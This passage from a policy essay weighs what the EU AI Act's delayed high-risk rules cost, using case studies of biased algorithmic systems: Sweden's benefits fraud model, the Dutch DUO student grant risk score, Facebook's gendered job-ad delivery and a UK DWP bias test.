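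The data don't show how many parents lost money. The agency replied that selecting some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always made the final decision. In that reply, the agency overlooked the burden of the investigation itself, which Lighthouse Reports says can leave people without benefits they are entitled to.

The Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide on essential benefits. This probably covers the model, though the agency could argue that the model only chose whom to check. The agency would have had to assess the model's effect on people's rights before using it and, if it had built the model itself, check the data for bias. These duties might have exposed the problem earlier without solving it. In 2018 the supervisory body concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment, but the agency rejected the finding.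 The agency then designed its own fairness test. Lighthouse calculated that a model could pass this test while selecting nearly four times as many women as men. The Act sets no numerical limit on bias, so the agency could have passed its own test and declared that it complied with the Act. However, the Act would have let an outside authority check the documentation and order changes.

Data-protection law already applied. Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, after the journalists published their findings. The agency under inspection answered in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November with its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), which does not settle whether the agency had broken the law.

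An agency spokesperson said in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* that the agency had stopped using the model "to assess whether it complies with the new European AI regulation". This suggests that the Act can protect people before anyone enforces it, but it doesn't show that a delay would have kept the model running. The data-protection inspection was already under way, and the high-risk rules gave the agency until 2030 to make such an old system comply. The agency may have been more worried about the ban on social scoring, which already applied.

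### The Netherlands: home visits to students

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to look for students who falsely claimed the higher grant for living away from home. Students scored higher if they were young, attended a vocational college or lived close to their parents. Officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*.

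DUO said that it did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on that basis. But students with a non-European migration background scored higher on its criteria, so it checked them more often, Computable reported. Journalists found that 97% of 376 cases handled by lawyers involved students from ethnic minorities. The share among all accused students may have been different, since the sample covers only those who had a lawyer. The Dutch data-protection authority found that DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to DataGuidance, and concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful.

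The Dutch government set aside €61 million in November 2024 to repay students, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024), and later another €80 million for compensation. The total is about twice the Commission's low estimate of what companies across the EU would save each year from the high-risk delay. This gives an idea of how expensive one badly designed system can be, although the total and the estimate are not directly comparable, because the Dutch money makes up for 11 years of checks and part of it returns grants that students should never have lost.

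A check for bias would more plausibly have helped here than in Sweden, because DUO had not looked for the problem. According to DutchNews.nl (2023), a spokesperson said DUO had not formally evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012. Comparing the students it visited with all grant recipients would probably have revealed the pattern. But the high-risk rules might not have covered the score. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. DUO's score may be excluded because it was based on three criteria chosen from experience.

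Existing law already prohibited what DUO did, but nobody stopped it for 11 years, and journalists exposed it. Similarly, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The data-protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for using data on applicants' dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The fine came after the damage, whereas the high-risk rules require checks before a system goes into use.

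### Facebook: who sees a job advertisement

The campaign group Global Witness tested how Facebook distributes job advertisements in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. KVIA reported that Facebook showed advertisements for mechanic jobs mostly to men and for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Facebook's owner, Meta, was indirectly discriminating by gender.

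The Institute relied on Dutch equal-treatment law. It held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and correct it, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, an account by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that France's rights ombudsman also found indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to act. Meta rejected the French decision, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

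The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that targets job advertisements. Meta could argue that its algorithm distributes every kind of advertisement and is not intended for recruitment. If the rules did apply, Meta would have to check for bias and would very likely find this bias, since campaigners discovered it from outside the company. Equal treatment law already required much the same monitoring. The AI Act would mainly add the risk of a large fine and a duty to keep evidence of the checks.

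This kind of harm is hard to deal with through complaints alone. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic's job doesn't know she missed it, so she has no reason to complain. A duty on the company to look for the problem doesn't depend on a victim noticing. But Facebook's algorithm was in use long before August 2026, so it would be exempt even under the original timetable until Meta significantly changed its design. Meta also has no final deadline for complying, unlike the Swedish agency, which has until 2030.

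### How many people a delay harms

These cases show that harm occurs in the areas the high-risk rules are meant to cover, but not how many people a 16-month delay harms. Estimating that would require figures nobody has: the number of new systems launched during the delay, the share that treat people unfairly, and the share of those faults that the rules would have caught.

Published cases are also a poor basis for estimates. Journalists look for scandals, so systems that work well rarely appear in their reports. Badly designed systems can stay hidden too. Lighthouse Reports sent information requests in nine countries and found the Swedish agency by far the most secretive. It could investigate that agency only because another public body released the data.

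Some evidence suggests that the required checks can find such faults. In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that selected benefit claims for fraud checks. It found "statistically significant" disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality, according to Computer Weekly. Britain is outside the EU, but the test resembles what the AI Act requires. The public learned of the result only through a freedom-of-information request. Finding a disparity also does not guarantee that an agency will correct it.

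### Whether unready rules would have protected anyone

Supporters of the delay can reply that rules don't protect anyone if nobody can apply them, and lawmakers gave a similar reason for the delay. Without an agreed way to measure bias or an authority to check compliance, a duty to prevent it could have produced a lot of paperwork but little protection. The Swedish agency's lenient fairness test shows how this might happen.

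People also kept some protection. The Act's prohibitions stayed in force. The amended Act leaves data-protection law in place, and equality law applies whether or not an AI system is exempt from the high-risk rules. Every official finding of discrimination in the Dutch and French cases rested on these laws.

This reply is strongest where a company needs a technical standard or a testing body, and weaker for simple duties on deployers. An employer doesn't need a standard to tell staff that it uses AI to assess them, or to put a competent person in charge of the system. It does need to know whether the system is high-risk, and the guidelines on that were late, but a tool that sorts CVs clearly is. Lawmakers could have kept such duties on the original timetable, as the data-protection authorities had suggested, and postponed the rest.

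The reply also doesn't justify the larger exemption. Lawmakers could have postponed the rules but left the cut-off at 2 August 2026. Companies would have had the same extra time to prepare, and a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply a month later. Some providers would then have had to adapt products designed before the standards existed, which can be expensive. But the original Act already required this for medical devices first sold between August 2026 and August 2027. It also gave providers of older general-purpose models two extra years to comply, not a permanent exemption.
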